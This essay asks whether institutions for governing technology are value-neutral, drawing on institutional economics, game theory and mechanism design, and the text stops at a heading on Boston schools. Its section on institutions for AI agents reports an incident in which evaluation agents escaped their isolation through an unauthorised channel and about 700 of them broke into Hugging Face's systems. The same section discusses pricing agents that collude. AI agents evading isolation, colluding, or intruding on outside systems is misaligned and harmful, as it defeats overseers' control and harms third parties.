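# Are Institutions for Governing Technology Neutral? Values, Conflicts of Interest and Who Designs the Rules

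## What "neutral" and "value-laden" mean when said of an institution

Societies govern technology through treaties, regulators, standards committees and expert panels. States divide up radio frequencies by treaty, medicines agencies decide which drugs a company may sell, and committees of engineers set the shape of a plug. These institutions also settle what people owe one another when a technology does harm, whose interests count, and how disputes end. Economists, political scientists and philosophers disagree about whether they favour some interests over others. Some see them as tools that help people deal with one another without changing anyone's aims, while others see them as the outcome of a fight over who gains. The disagreement affects who should write the rules, which is a pressing question for advanced AI, where governments and companies are still writing many of the rules.

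An institution is value-laden if it embodies a judgement, on which reasonable people can differ, about what people owe, whose interests count or how conflicts should end. Whether an institution is neutral is hard to settle partly because "neutral" has at least three meanings, and an institution can easily be neutral in one and partial in another. Both words are more useful once it is clear what an institution is.

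### Rules, habits and the bodies that run them

The economic historian Douglass North (1991), in *Institutions*, gave the standard definition: "the humanly devised constraints that structure political, economic and social interaction". These include formal constraints, such as constitutions, laws and property rights, and informal ones, such as customs, taboos and codes of conduct. North argued that people devised both to create order and make exchange less uncertain. In *Economic Performance through Time*, North (1993) also counted enforcement as part of an institution, and remarked in passing that those with bargaining power create the formal rules to suit themselves.

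Some game theorists define institutions by what people do. They treat an institution as an equilibrium, a stable pattern of behaviour from which nobody gains by departing alone. The philosophers Hindriks and Guala (2014) illustrate the appeal of this definition with two laws in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*. A French law of 1799 forbade women to wear trousers. It was still on the books in 2010, when ten ministers proposed repealing it, although nobody had tried to enforce it for a long time. In many North American states the speed limit is 65 miles per hour, but many cars travel at 65 to 75. If the police fine everyone well above 75 and ignore anyone doing 67, drivers have a reason to stay under 75 but none to stay under 65, so the posted limit is little more than a signal.

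Hindriks and Guala combine both views, defining institutions as rules that people have an incentive to follow. The economist Hodgson (2015) replied in *On defining institutions* that definitions are for classifying things, and that behavioural outcomes are a poor basis for doing so. In *The Rules of the Game*, the political scientist Shepsle (2016) distinguishes the two sides by what each takes for granted. North takes the rules as given and looks for the behaviour that follows, whereas the rival school treats the rules themselves as part of a larger equilibrium.

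For asking about neutrality, it is enough to define an institution as "a set of rules, formal or informal, that structures how people deal with one another," as long as one remembers that a rule may be enforced differently from how it is written. A posted speed limit applies equally to all drivers, but it is not neutral in practice if the police stop only out-of-state drivers for going 72 mph.

North also separated institutions from organisations. Institutions are the rules of the game and organisations are the players, which include firms, churches, political parties and regulatory bodies. People don't usually make this distinction in ordinary speech, and neither do most sociologists. The philosopher Seumas Miller, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions*, follows the sociologists and points out that institutions such as governments, universities and hospitals often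 are organisations. North's usage is still more useful for discussing bias, because it separates faults in the rules from faults in the people who apply them, and the two need very different remedies. For example, a statute can be unfair even if the agency administering it is scrupulous, while officials who take bribes can misapply a fair one.

### Three commitments in one licensing rule

Suppose a town adopts the following (invented) rule.

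> Nobody may fly a delivery drone over the town without a licence. A licensed operator must keep the noise at the nearest home below 50 decibels and pay for any damage its drones do on the ground. Anyone who lives within 200 metres of a proposed route may object to it. A panel of three engineers decides objections by majority, and its decision is final.

It reads like a technical document, but it contains answers to three questions that no measurement could settle.

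One is about obligations. The operator must pay for a broken greenhouse even if it took every care. The town could have made operators pay only when they were careless, or left greenhouse owners to insure themselves. As long as the noise stays at 49 decibels, the operator owes nothing to a resident who can't sleep.

Another is about standing, which a person has if an institution must take that person's gains and losses into account. This rule gives standing to someone living 190 metres from the route, but not to someone at 210 metres, the van driver whose job the drones will replace, the family that moves in next year, or a nesting bird. *What Is Quality of Government?* (Rothstein and Teorell, 2008) calls the underlying problem of how many to include the "demos" question.

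The remaining commitment concerns how conflicts are settled, since each procedure tends to favour a different sort of complaint. Three engineers will probably treat an objection as a matter of measurement. A court would look for an infringed right, and a local referendum would go by the majority. If the town left the parties to bargain, the operator might pay the neighbours to drop their objections.

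Expertise matters here because an acoustician can estimate how many people will wake at 50 decibels and how many more at 55. But acoustics can't settle how many broken nights a faster parcel is worth. The rule still implies an answer to that question, which is enough to make it value-laden.

### Neutral in aim, in effect, in application

Philosophers have studied neutrality most closely in a narrower debate, about whether a liberal state should stay neutral between its citizens' rival ideas of a worthwhile life, or "conceptions of the good". Their distinctions apply fairly well to rules about drones. The political theorist Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), starts from a simple scheme in which a state has certain intentions, adopts a policy, and can expect that policy to have certain effects. One can look for neutrality at each stage.

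An institution is neutral in aim if nobody intends it to favour anyone. Patten thinks this test is too easy to pass. Legislators might establish an official church without any view on whether its teaching is true or valuable, only because they expect that associating the state with the majority religion will strengthen the state's authority. Their aim and their justification would both be neutral between religions, since neither rests on a judgement about the worth of a faith. Yet an official church clearly favours one religion over the others.

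Neutrality in effect is too strict a test, because almost nothing passes it. If the noise test for a drone fleet costs 20,000 dollars whatever the fleet's size, a company with 2,000 drones pays 10 dollars a drone and a start-up with two pays 10,000. The rule fails the test even if nobody intended this result. Patten observes that even the least controversial liberal principles would fail. Dull and unpopular ways of life fare worse under basic liberties than under a regime that stops people from leaving them, and a fair distribution of resources is hard on people with expensive tastes. He takes the point partly from the philosopher Kymlicka's *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989). Defenders of state neutrality generally mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

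A further difficulty is that Patten's definition measures effects against "an appropriate baseline", which has to be chosen before anyone can say whether a rule is neutral in effect. The drone rule leaves residents worse off than if no drones flew, but better off than if flying were unrestricted.

Patten's own proposal is "neutrality of treatment", which looks at the content of the policy. If a council opens a playing field to any group that signs up, the many softball players may soon have regular games while the few cricketers never raise a team. Patten counts the policy as neutral despite its very unequal effects, because it gives both groups the same rights. On his account, a tax of 15% on the goods one way of life needs and 25% on those its rival needs would not be neutral, even if it changed nobody's habits. The philosopher Tahzib (2019) treats state neutrality as a plural notion with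 consequential, justificatory and intentional dimensions, rather than choosing one conception.

An institution is neutral in application if officials apply it alike to everyone, whatever its content. Neutrality of treatment is easily mistaken for this. Rothstein and Teorell call neutrality in application impartiality and make it the core of good government. By their definition, officials implementing a law or policy may consider nothing about the citizen or the case that the law or policy has not stipulated beforehand. Bribery and nepotism violate this norm, as does a clerk who refuses child support to parents of a particular ethnic group. The child support programme itself does not violate it, although it openly favours poor families with children.

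The norm therefore leaves the content of policy almost entirely open, as Rothstein and Teorell intend. They write that there may be good reasons to cut pensions and spend more on families, but that there is "no such thing as an impartial way to decide" between pensioners and families. They also worry that if good government included having the right policies, and experts at bodies such as the World Bank could certify which those were, parties and voters would have little left to argue about.

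Critics doubt that even impartial application is possible. Rothstein and Teorell quote the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that nobody can adopt a completely impersonal point of view. They reply that officials need to be impartial only in their official work. A judge may favour her own children at home and bargain over the price of a house, provided that she steps aside when a relative's case comes before her. This reply works well for conflicts of interest, where there is something definite to declare, but less well for Young's concern about outlook, because a judge brings her assumptions into court even when she isn't related to anyone there.

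### Unequal effects, value judgements and the making of interests

"Institutions are not neutral" can mean three things. The weakest claim, which hardly anyone disputes, is that institutions have unequal effects. A stronger claim is that choosing an institution requires a value judgement, so no amount of information about the options would settle the choice. The strongest is that institutions shape the interests they are said to serve.

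Unequal effects don't by themselves show that an institution depends on a contested value judgement. Suppose a common plug is worth 3 to a frequent traveller and 1 to someone who seldom leaves home, and the only alternative, a jumble of incompatible plugs, is worth 0 to both. The traveller gains more, but both people prefer the common plug, so one can recommend it without deciding whose interests matter more. The recommendation does assume that it is good to make everyone better off, which is a value judgement of a sort, though few people would reject it. A contested judgement is needed when people's rankings of the options conflict, and they may agree even when the benefits are unequal.

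Equality does not get rid of value judgements either. Patten calls neutrality a "downstream" value, meaning that people adopt it for reasons that are not themselves neutral. For example, people drafting a constitution might protect all speech, whatever its content, because they believe, as John Stuart Mill did, that free argument reveals the truth.

The claim that institutions shape people's interests is stronger. Two people with fixed desires can still disagree over a rule, so the need for a value judgement doesn't show that the rule shaped what they want. Miller classes North's theory as "atomistic" because it builds institutions out of the actions of individuals and doesn't define those individuals by their institutional roles. Holistic theories, such as that of the sociologist Émile Durkheim, begin with the social system and work down to its parts. But even North partly supports the stronger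 claim. He said that where the rules reward piracy, piratical organisations will come into existence. A pirate company's interest in badly defended shipping is then a product of the rules, though the pirates' wish for money presumably came first.

### Two games

Suppose two drone makers, Alder and Birch, must each choose a radio signal, X or Y, that their drones use to detect one another. This is a pure coordination problem if both firms want their signals to match and neither cares which signal they use. Let each firm's payoff be 1 if the signals match and 0 if they don't. If each firm chooses by tossing its own coin, the signals match half the time and each firm's average payoff is 0.5. A standards committee that announces "X" raises both payoffs to 1, and announcing "Y" would have done as much good.

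Now suppose Alder has already built equipment for X and Birch for Y. Both still need to match, but each would rather match on its own signal. In each cell below, Alder's payoff comes first.

| | Birch chooses X | Birch chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| Alder chooses X | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Alder chooses Y | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

This is distributive conflict: disagreement over which of several mutually beneficial arrangements to adopt, because each favours different people. Matching on X is an equilibrium and so is matching on Y. With no rule and no way to communicate, the firms have no obvious way to pick between them. Game theory also offers a "mixed" equilibrium, in which each firm randomises so as to leave the other indifferent between its options. (How people play such games in laboratories is a separate matter.)

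If Alder chooses X with probability *p*, Birch expects 2*p* from choosing X and 3(1 − *p*) from choosing Y. These are equal when *p* = 3/5. By the same reasoning, Birch chooses Y with probability 3/5 and X with probability 2/5. Both choose X with probability 3/5 × 2/5 = 6/25 and both choose Y with probability 2/5 × 3/5 = 6/25, so their choices match with probability 12/25, or 48%. Each firm's average payoff is 3 × 6/25 + 2 × 6/25 = 1.2.

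That is less than the 2 a firm gets when it adopts its rival's signal, so each firm would prefer its rival's standard to no standard. But the gains are unequal. If the committee picks X, Alder gains 1.8 over the uncoordinated result and Birch gains 0.8.

Economists use the Pareto frontier, the set of arrangements from which nobody can gain unless someone else loses, to describe the difference between the games. In the pure coordination game, the frontier is a single pair of payoffs, (1, 1), which the players can reach with either signal. In the conflict game, both (3, 2) and (2, 3) lie on the frontier. Avoiding waste rules out mismatched signals but doesn't settle which of these two outcomes to choose. Comparing total payoffs doesn't settle it either, since both totals are 5.

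The committee could toss a fair coin. If both firms abide by the result, they always match, and each expects 2.5, up from 1.2. A weighted coin is just as efficient. If X comes up with probability *w*, Alder expects 2 + *w* and Birch 3 − *w*, and every value of *w* gives another point on the frontier. A fair coin looks neutral, but it appeals to people because they think the firms have equal claims. Someone who thought Birch deserved more because it had spent more on its equipment would want a coin weighted in Birch's favour.

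The weighting is harder to see in other devices. Hindriks and Guala discuss a game about land in which the person who uses a plot gets 2 and the one who stays off gets 1, but both get 0 if they fight over it. The rule "whoever arrived first may use it" prevents the fights. If each person is equally likely to arrive first, both average 1.5. But if one has a faster horse and arrives first nine times in ten, the averages become 1.9 and 1.1, even though the rule is worded the same for everyone and everyone obeys it.

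When there were only two options, the common plug, at (3, 1), was uncontroversial. Adding a third option, a common plug with a payment of 1 from the traveller to the person at home, makes (2, 2) available. Both points are on the frontier, and the two people now disagree about which to choose. Whether a choice needs a contested value judgement can therefore depend on who drew up the list of options. The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that international disputes over communications were about which point on the frontier to choose, rather than how to reach it.

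There are four views of what these numbers show about institutions. On the first, institutions are coordination tools, and the rise from 1.2 to at least 2 matters far more than the gap between 2 and 3. On the second, somebody has to choose a point on the frontier, but a designer can leave that choice to others and work out, as a technician, which rules will reach it. On the third, the gap between 2 and 3 explains which institutions exist, because the stronger party gets the signal it wants. On the fourth and most radical view, institutions partly determine the 2s and 3s themselves, so nobody can use those numbers as an independent measure of how well an institution serves people.

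## The case that institutions are coordination tools

Economists and political scientists who see institutions as coordination tools argue that people create and keep obeying them because everyone involved would do worse without them.

### Conventions that nobody has to enforce

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate when they can't talk to each other. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they hadn't arranged a place or time. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Other places would have worked as well, but each person expected the other to think of the station. Schelling called such options focal points, and thought that fairness could make an option stand out in the same way.

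In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis turned this idea into a definition. A pattern of behaviour in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone follows it, everyone expects the others to follow it, and everyone prefers to follow it as long as the others do. There must also be another pattern that people would have preferred to follow if the others had followed it. All this must be common knowledge, meaning everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Driving on the left fits the definition, but eating and sleeping don't, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, although everyone does both. Lewis's account is arguably still the standard one in philosophy, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), which gives the example of groups that greet each other by shaking hands, bowing or kissing on the cheek.

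Lewis added a condition, important for neutrality, that people must have roughly the same preferences over all the combinations of their possible actions. Two drone makers who don't care which signal they share clearly meet this condition. Alder and Birch, who each have equipment to protect, meet it only if the difference between 3 and 2 is small enough to ignore.

In *Social Yes; Contract No*, the political theorist Russell Hardin (2014) applies the idea to whole systems of government. He argues that founding a constitution is a massive act of coordination, and that people accept the result mainly because moving everyone to new rules is so hard. Anyone who defies an established convention tends to suffer for it even if nobody sets out to punish them. A motorist on the wrong side of the road, for example, has good reason to move over whether or not the police are watching. *Punishment, Public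 Law Enforcement and the Protective State* (Lewisch, 1995) gives language, money and some rules of the road as examples of such self-enforcing rules.

A simple example shows how strong this hold can be. Suppose a person who follows the old rule gets a payoff of 2 times the share of other people who follow it, and a person who follows a new rule gets 3 times the share who follow that one. If everyone switched to the new rule, each person's payoff would rise from 2 to 3. But when a share *s* of the others have switched, a person gains by switching only if 3*s* is greater than 2(1 − *s*), which means *s* must be above 2/5. The first person to switch gets nothing, because no one else follows the new rule yet. A rule can therefore last for centuries without being the best one available, even for the people who obey it. Hardin claims only that accepting the rules usually serves people better than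 trying to change them.

### Making deals cheaper to strike and keep

Convention theory works best where nobody is tempted to cheat. In most business deals someone is tempted to, and economists explain the institutions around these deals by transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, bargaining, and monitoring and enforcing agreements.

Ronald Coase introduced the idea in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), where he asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. A drone maker could hire its engineers by the hour and bargain over each task, but it would spend much of the day working out what each task should cost. So it employs them and tells them what to do.

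Oliver Williamson, in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), paid more attention to what happens after people sign a contract. If a supplier builds a mould that fits only one customer's drones, the customer can later demand a lower price, because the mould is useless to anyone else. A supplier who foresees this will refuse the job or ask for protection, such as a long contract or a deposit. A merger would also remove the problem. Williamson advised seeking "credible commitments" in advance rather than answering one betrayal with another.

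Milgrom and Roberts (1990) summarise Coase's central claim as the view that people tend to organise economic activity to maximise the expected total wealth of the parties affected. If production costs are separate from the costs of exchange, people therefore choose the arrangement with the lowest transaction costs. The claim is about total wealth, which can be as large as possible however people divide it.

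North took the argument beyond firms. Simple institutions are enough for people who know each other well and deal with each other repeatedly. A modern economy depends on exchange among large numbers of strangers, and defining and enforcing their agreements takes resources. On this account, courts, weights and measures, and product standards exist because they reduce the resources needed enough to make such exchange worthwhile.

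### How congressional committees protect a bargain

The political scientist Barry Weingast summarised the view: "The essence of institutions is to enforce mutually beneficial exchange and cooperation." Moe (2005) quotes the line in *Power and Political Institutions* to criticise it. Weingast and the economist William Marshall had earlier worked out a detailed example in *The Industrial Organization of Congress* (1988), which examines how members of the US Congress manage to trade support with one another.

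Legislators want benefits for their districts because these help them win re-election. Few interests have a majority of legislators behind them, so most legislators need help from colleagues who want something else. They could trade votes, but Weingast and Marshall argue that many trades would fail. For example, legislators who want dams might trade votes with legislators who want a regulatory agency that will serve their constituents for years. Once the dams are built, the first group no longer needs the second and can join other legislators in abolishing the agency.

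The second group can foresee this. As an invented example, suppose the agency is worth 10 to them if it lasts and nothing if it doesn't, and their constituents pay 4 towards the dams. If the agency has a 30% chance of lasting, the deal is worth 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1, so they turn it down, whereas at a 90% chance it would be worth 5.

Promises to support a later bill are also risky. The bill may change before the vote, and a member who wants to back out can say that voters at home have turned against it, which colleagues can't easily check. A reputation for keeping promises helps, but Weingast and Marshall think it isn't enough when members have private information and can't foresee every event.

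Their answer is the committee system. In their model, only the committee responsible for a subject can bring a bill on it to a vote, and members can keep their committee seats as long as they keep winning re-election. If the dam builders try to abolish the agency, the committee where the agency's supporters sit can block the bill. Members can therefore give up influence over other subjects in return for more influence over one, without relying on each other's promises. A majority of the whole chamber must still approve a committee's bills, which limits what the committee can take.

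Even the way newcomers get committee seats encourages them to ask for what they value most. Those who ask for the most powerful committees and fail usually end up on one nobody wants, such as the Post Office committee. When there was less than one effective request per vacancy, 94% of newcomers got their first choice, compared with 31% when there were more than two.

Weingast and Marshall collected a good deal of evidence that members of Congress sit on committees that benefit their districts. In 1978 members of the House Armed Services Committee averaged 76.8 on an index of support for a strong national defence, compared with 59.1 for the rest of the House. In 1970 applications for water and sewage grants succeeded 31% of the time if the local member sat on the relevant appropriations subcommittee, and 18% if the member sat on neither that subcommittee nor the committee that authorised the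 grants.

These figures fit the model, but Weingast and Marshall concede that they don't directly test it against vote trading. The figures would also fit a less flattering account, in which members use committees to divide benefits among themselves. One study that Weingast and Marshall cite found that the Federal Trade Commission brought disproportionately few antitrust suits against firms in districts represented on the subcommittees overseeing it. The firms and their representatives gained, but the theory doesn't count the losses of any customers they overcharged, because those customers took no part in the exchange.

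### Treaties as solutions to problems

Governments have no legislature above them to protect their bargains. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that they still have reason to build "regimes", the rules and expectations that govern an area such as trade, because regimes supply information and make agreements easier to reach and keep.

The argument depends on the parties dealing with each other repeatedly. Suppose two states each get 3 a year if both keep a treaty and 1 a year if both break it. A state that breaks it alone gets 5 that year, after which the other stops cooperating for good and both get 1 a year. If a state values next year's payoff at δ times this year's, keeping the treaty is worth 3/(1 − δ) and breaking it is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). The state does at least as well by keeping the treaty if δ is at least 1/2. If the one-year payoff from cheating rises from 5 to 9,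 δ must be at least 3/4, so only a more patient state will comply.

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, use this threshold to measure how serious an enforcement problem is. They argue that international institutions differ so much because states design each one to suit the problem it has to solve. They try to predict five features of institutions from four kinds of cause: the number of states involved, uncertainty, the temptation to cheat, and disagreement over how to share the gains. Eight case studies, on subjects from airline fares to prisoners of war, then examined 15 of the project's 16 conjectures. The table gives one conjecture for each feature, with the results they reported at the end of the project in *Rational Design* (2001).

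| Feature | What it settles | One conjecture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Who may join | Stricter when states are more tempted to cheat | Contradicted in all three studies that examined it |
| Scope | Which issues the institution covers | Wider when states disagree more over shares | Supported in one study, doubtful in another |
| Centralisation | Whether one body carries out shared tasks | Greater when more states are involved | Supported in both studies |
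| Control | How members make decisions | Each state has less when more are involved | Contradicted in the only study |
| Flexibility | How the rules adjust to new circumstances | Greater when states know less about what will happen | Supported in all five studies |

The flexibility conjecture was the best supported. States that can't foresee a deal's effects don't want to be locked into it, so they add escape clauses or agree to renegotiate. Trade agreements, for example, let a government suspend some obligations when imports surge.

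Koremenos and her colleagues expected states to keep likely cheats out, as a club does. This membership conjecture failed because, for example, a treaty that leaves out an upstream polluter doesn't help the countries downstream. On the Rhine, the Netherlands had to compensate France, which was both the polluter and the more powerful state.

Of the 37 findings, 25 strongly supported the conjectures and four strongly contradicted them. That is a good result for predictions that could have failed, though the researchers who tested them belonged to the project that proposed them. Contributors also tested only the conjectures most relevant to their cases. Koremenos and colleagues warn that a study can miss situations where the problem was present but the predicted feature wasn't.

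Conflict over shares is part of this theory from the start. When Canada and the United States divide up the salmon catch off the west coast, they may know the total and still disagree about each country's quota. Koremenos and colleagues call this a distribution problem and predict that states will respond by admitting more members, adding issues on which they can trade concessions, or making the agreement easier to revise. Seven of the nine tests involving distribution problems supported the predictions. But the predictions concern the form of the agreement, not which country gets more salmon, and Koremenos and colleagues accept that power may help to explain "who gets what".

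### When winners can pay losers

If the winners from a policy gain more than the losers lose, the winners can compensate the losers and still be better off. The political Coase theorem applies this idea to government. If everyone affected can bargain at no cost and make binding promises, they will adopt whichever policy produces the largest total gain, and the distribution of political power will affect only who pays whom.

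Suppose a government is considering moving a band of radio frequencies from television broadcasters to phone companies. The phone companies would gain 80 million dollars and the broadcasters would lose 50 million, for a net gain of 30 million. If the broadcasters can veto the move, the phone companies can pay them 60 million to agree, which leaves the broadcasters 10 million better off and the phone companies 20 million better off. If instead the phone companies have enough influence to take the band without paying, the band still moves, but the broadcasters lose 50 million.

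Now suppose the band is worth only 40 million to the phone companies. Moving it would destroy 10 million in value, so broadcasters with a veto will refuse. If the phone companies have the power to take the band, the broadcasters can pay them 45 million not to. The band stays where it is in both cases, as the theorem predicts, but in the second the broadcasters have paid 45 million to keep it.

On these assumptions, politics wastes nothing, though it may still treat some people badly. The assumptions are also hard to meet. Moe objects that such bargains are usually too hard to arrange, and the economist Daron Acemoglu objects that nobody can force a ruler to keep a promise of payment.

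### Institutions for AI agents

Some AI researchers have recently borrowed this idea. Developers commonly train AI systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's answers and developers adjust the system towards the answers the raters prefer. Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, compares this to a city without property rights or traffic laws, where only constant policing keeps order. Chai would rather give the system an internal economy.

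Chai's system has five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, which compete for computing resources and earn them by performing well. Clear boundaries between the modules serve as property rights by making it possible to trace a failure to the module that caused it. Coase's argument about firms implies a limit on the number of modules, because running the competition uses computing power. The aim is to make good behaviour the most advantageous strategy for every module.

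Chai doesn't claim that this removes value judgements. People must still decide how many modules there are and what each one does, and Chai calls alignment "a political problem of balancing competing legitimate claims". The proposal also needs a way to recognise bad behaviour before designers can discourage it, and recognising it is already the hard part of rating answers.

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, apply the idea to dealings between AI agents. They propose a "governance graph", a formal description of who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized, and how to record and review the evidence. Rewards and penalties change the agents' payoffs while they work. This approach is close to mechanism design, a branch of economics.

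They worry particularly that agents which behave well alone may collude when they meet. Suppose that a pricing agent earns 10 by colluding with its rivals and 6 by competing. A fine of 8 with a 60% chance of detection lowers the expected return from collusion to 10 − 0.6 × 8 = 5.2, so competing becomes the better choice. This is a sensible use of incentives, but it doesn't fit Weingast's summary well. Collusion is itself a mutually beneficial exchange among the agents, and the institution exists to stop it because somebody decided that consumers' interests come first.

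*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) makes this division explicit by distinguishing collective capability, which is what a population of agents can achieve together, from collective alignment, which is whether its activities stay within purposes and limits that people have set. An incident in July 2026 shows that agents can work together effectively while breaking those limits. About 1,200 AI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI were supposed to work in isolation, but they found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, shared discoveries and divided up tasks. About 700 of them then joined in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about the evaluation.

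This coordination succeeded, and better coordination would have made the outcome worse. Törnberg concludes that people must keep the authority to decide what the agents are for and which risks are acceptable, and that whoever holds that authority must answer to the people affected. Lower transaction costs can't make authority legitimate in this way. Törnberg also cautions that theories about human institutions may not apply to agents that operators can copy or replace, and proposes testing the theories by placing matched populations of agents under different rules.

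### The freedom to walk away

The coordination view is most convincing where membership is voluntary. Koremenos and colleagues observe that states that don't want to be bound by the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty generally stay out rather than sign and cheat. States that join an agreement and stay in it probably expect to gain something. The view also explains why institutions stay stable after the balance of power changes. Germany and Japan still lack permanent seats on the UN Security Council because they haven't been able to undo a decision made in 1944–45, but they remain in the UN, presumably because leaving would be worse.

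But unless people can opt out of an institution that harms them, their membership doesn't show that they all benefit from it. A firm can usually turn down a contract that would harm it, but a citizen who loses a vote about a new regulator has to obey that regulator or, as Moe points out, leave the country.

Even a real right to leave may be of little use. While Alder and Birch were both still guessing, Birch could refuse a common standard and expect 1.2. Once Alder is certain to use X, Birch gets 2 by joining and nothing by refusing. Birch will join, and we can infer from its decision only that it prefers 2 to nothing.

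## The case for separating the designer's work from value judgements

When Birch adopts its rival's signal because the alternative is nothing, we learn little about whether that signal was the right one. Somebody still has to choose between (3, 2) and (2, 3). Many economists who design institutions accept that this choice is a value judgement but deny that it is theirs to make. On their view, the public or its representatives supply the goal and the designer finds rules that achieve it, just as an engineer can work out how to build a bridge without deciding whether the town needs one.

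### Finding rules that reach a given goal

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works out rules under which self-interested people produce a chosen result. It grew out of an argument about socialism, which van Basshuysen (2019) recounts in *Philosophical and Ethical Aspects of Economic Design*. Friedrich Hayek objected that planners could match a market only if they knew as much about people's wants and resources as the market reveals, and that people have little reason to tell them. In the early 1970s Leonid Hurwicz put this objection in mathematical form.

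A designer in Hurwicz's tradition takes a social goal as given. Reaching it depends on private information, such as what people want or can afford, and the designer assumes that people will lie about this if lying benefits them. The designer therefore looks for "incentive-compatible" rules, under which self-interest leads each person to do what the goal requires.

Suppose a council wants to let one rooftop landing pad to the drone maker that values it most. The pad is worth 80,000 dollars to Alder and 60,000 to Birch, but the council knows neither figure. If it asks them, both firms will exaggerate. If it takes sealed bids and makes the winner pay its own bid, both will bid less than the pad is worth to them, and Alder may lose by bidding too low.

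The council can instead give the pad to the highest bidder but charge the second-highest bid. If both firms bid honestly, Alder wins and pays 60,000. Alder would gain nothing by bidding more, and bidding less would either change nothing or cause it to lose the pad. Birch could win only by bidding more than 80,000, and it would then pay 80,000 for a pad it values at 60,000. Neither firm gains by misstating its value, so the pad goes where the council intended.

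A council that cared more about money could add a minimum price of 70,000 dollars. Alder would then pay 10,000 more, but in a year with two poorer bidders the pad might stand empty. The council can use mechanism design to describe this trade-off exactly, but it still has to decide for itself how much extra revenue would justify the risk of an empty pad, and whether the pad should have gone to the hospital.

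Early mechanism designers compared whole economic systems. From the 1980s the field turned to particular markets, and in 2002 Alvin Roth described the economist who works on them as an engineer. Roth had studied the clearing house that matches American medical graduates with training posts in hospitals. It was meant to produce a stable matching, in which no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to the matches they got. The procedure worked for a time but began to fail as more married couples entered the market. Roth showed that a stable matching may not exist when there are couples, and was later commissioned to redesign the system.

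The economist Tayfun Sönmez defers even more to stakeholders. In *Minimalist Market Design*, Sönmez (2023) advises designers to identify an institution's mission as its stakeholders understand it, find out what prevents the institution from fulfilling it, and fix only that. This keeps the designer's own preferences out of the reform. But Sönmez concedes in a footnote that a reform which preserves most of an institution may also preserve illegitimate aims built into it.

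### Li's model of the division of labour

The economist Shengwu Li states the position most carefully, in *Ethics and Market Design* (2017). Li begins with a set *D* of feasible designs, a set *C* of consequences, and a function *f*: *D* → *C* that gives the consequence of each design. A consequence here is a full description of a design's effects on the world. For a market in carbon permits, it would include the earth's temperature in two thousand years.

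A second function, *v*: *C* → *J*, assigns each consequence an overall judgement, such as "we ought to bring this about", from a set *J*. A design *d* is then evaluated by computing *v*(*f*(*d*)). Designers study *f* and ethicists study *v*, and each group can work independently of the other.

Li calls this model too simple. Economists usually base *v* on preference utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize the total satisfaction of people's preferences. This is convenient because economic models already contain preferences, but most philosophers reject the view. In a survey of 99 leading philosophy departments, only 24% of respondents accepted consequentialism, the broader family it belongs to. It is also hard to explain on this view what is wrong with driving a hard bargain with a desperate person, since that person agrees to the deal and prefers it to no deal.

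The model has another fault that a better theory of consequences would not fix. Suppose a university could predict from students' backgrounds exactly which courses they would choose. It could assign the courses without asking anyone, and every student would get the timetable they would have chosen. Li thinks that letting them choose would still be valuable. If so, the judgement depends on the procedure as well as the result, and the function has to become *v*: *D* × *C* → *J*.

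This allows for more kinds of ethical theory, but Li argues that designers still can't ignore ethics. *D* contains too many possible designs to examine them all, so anyone searching it needs some idea of what would make a design good. A designer without explicit criteria will default to familiar ones, such as revenue. Policymakers may also need help saying what they want, because a word like "fair" has several precise meanings that conflict.

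Li therefore adds a set *I* of intermediate judgements, such as "this design is efficient and transparent but does not protect privacy". A function *g*: *D* × *C* → *I* maps a design and its consequences to the intermediate judgements that hold for them, and *v*: *I* → *J* maps those judgements to an overall verdict. Designers should study *f* and *g*, reporting on welfare, fairness, transparency and so on without ranking them, and leave *v* to policymakers, stakeholders and ethicists. Li calls this "informed neutrality between reasonable ethical positions".

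In an auction where bidder A probably values the object more than bidder B does, the seller could raise more money by handicapping A, for example by requiring A to bid 110 dollars to beat B's bid of 100. The handicap violates equal treatment, but it also brings the two bidders' expected gains closer together, which makes it fairer by another definition. An informed and neutral designer reports both effects on fairness and asks the seller which kind of fairness matters.

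The division of labour can also resolve some moral disagreements. Someone may oppose a market in kidneys because they expect low prices and only poor sellers. If the price turned out to be high and well-off people sold too, that person might change their mind, because they had been wrong about *f* rather than *v*. And if a designer proves that no institution can have two properties at once, nobody can have a duty to provide both.

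Van Basshuysen accepts most of this but points out that designers can fail to be neutral or informed. Roth, for example, has treated public revulsion at kidney sales as a fact that designers must work around, while also arguing publicly for removing financial disincentives to donation. Van Basshuysen doesn't find this very troubling, since a policymaker can disagree with Roth and still use the analysis. A skewed list of intermediate judgements is worse. A policymaker who receives a report on efficiency and three sorts of fairness, but nothing on exploitation, may not notice the omission and may lack the mathematics to correct it.

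Li leaves open whose interests count, a question that comes before the other omissions. A footnote says that "a full theory would specify the morally relevant set of agents", and that this may not be straightforward when a design affects future generations or which people will exist. Economists face the same question, called standing, in cost-benefit analysis. I don't see how it can be left to *v* at the end. A designer who reports that a flight path maximises welfare has already decided whether to count the people 210 metres away. Li's scheme can accommodate this by reporting a separate result for each possible group, but somebody must still think of the groups.

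### Who set the goal in Boston?

Boston's public schools are a good test of the position because economists from this school of thought worked there twice, at the invitation or with the cooperation of officials who wanted their help.

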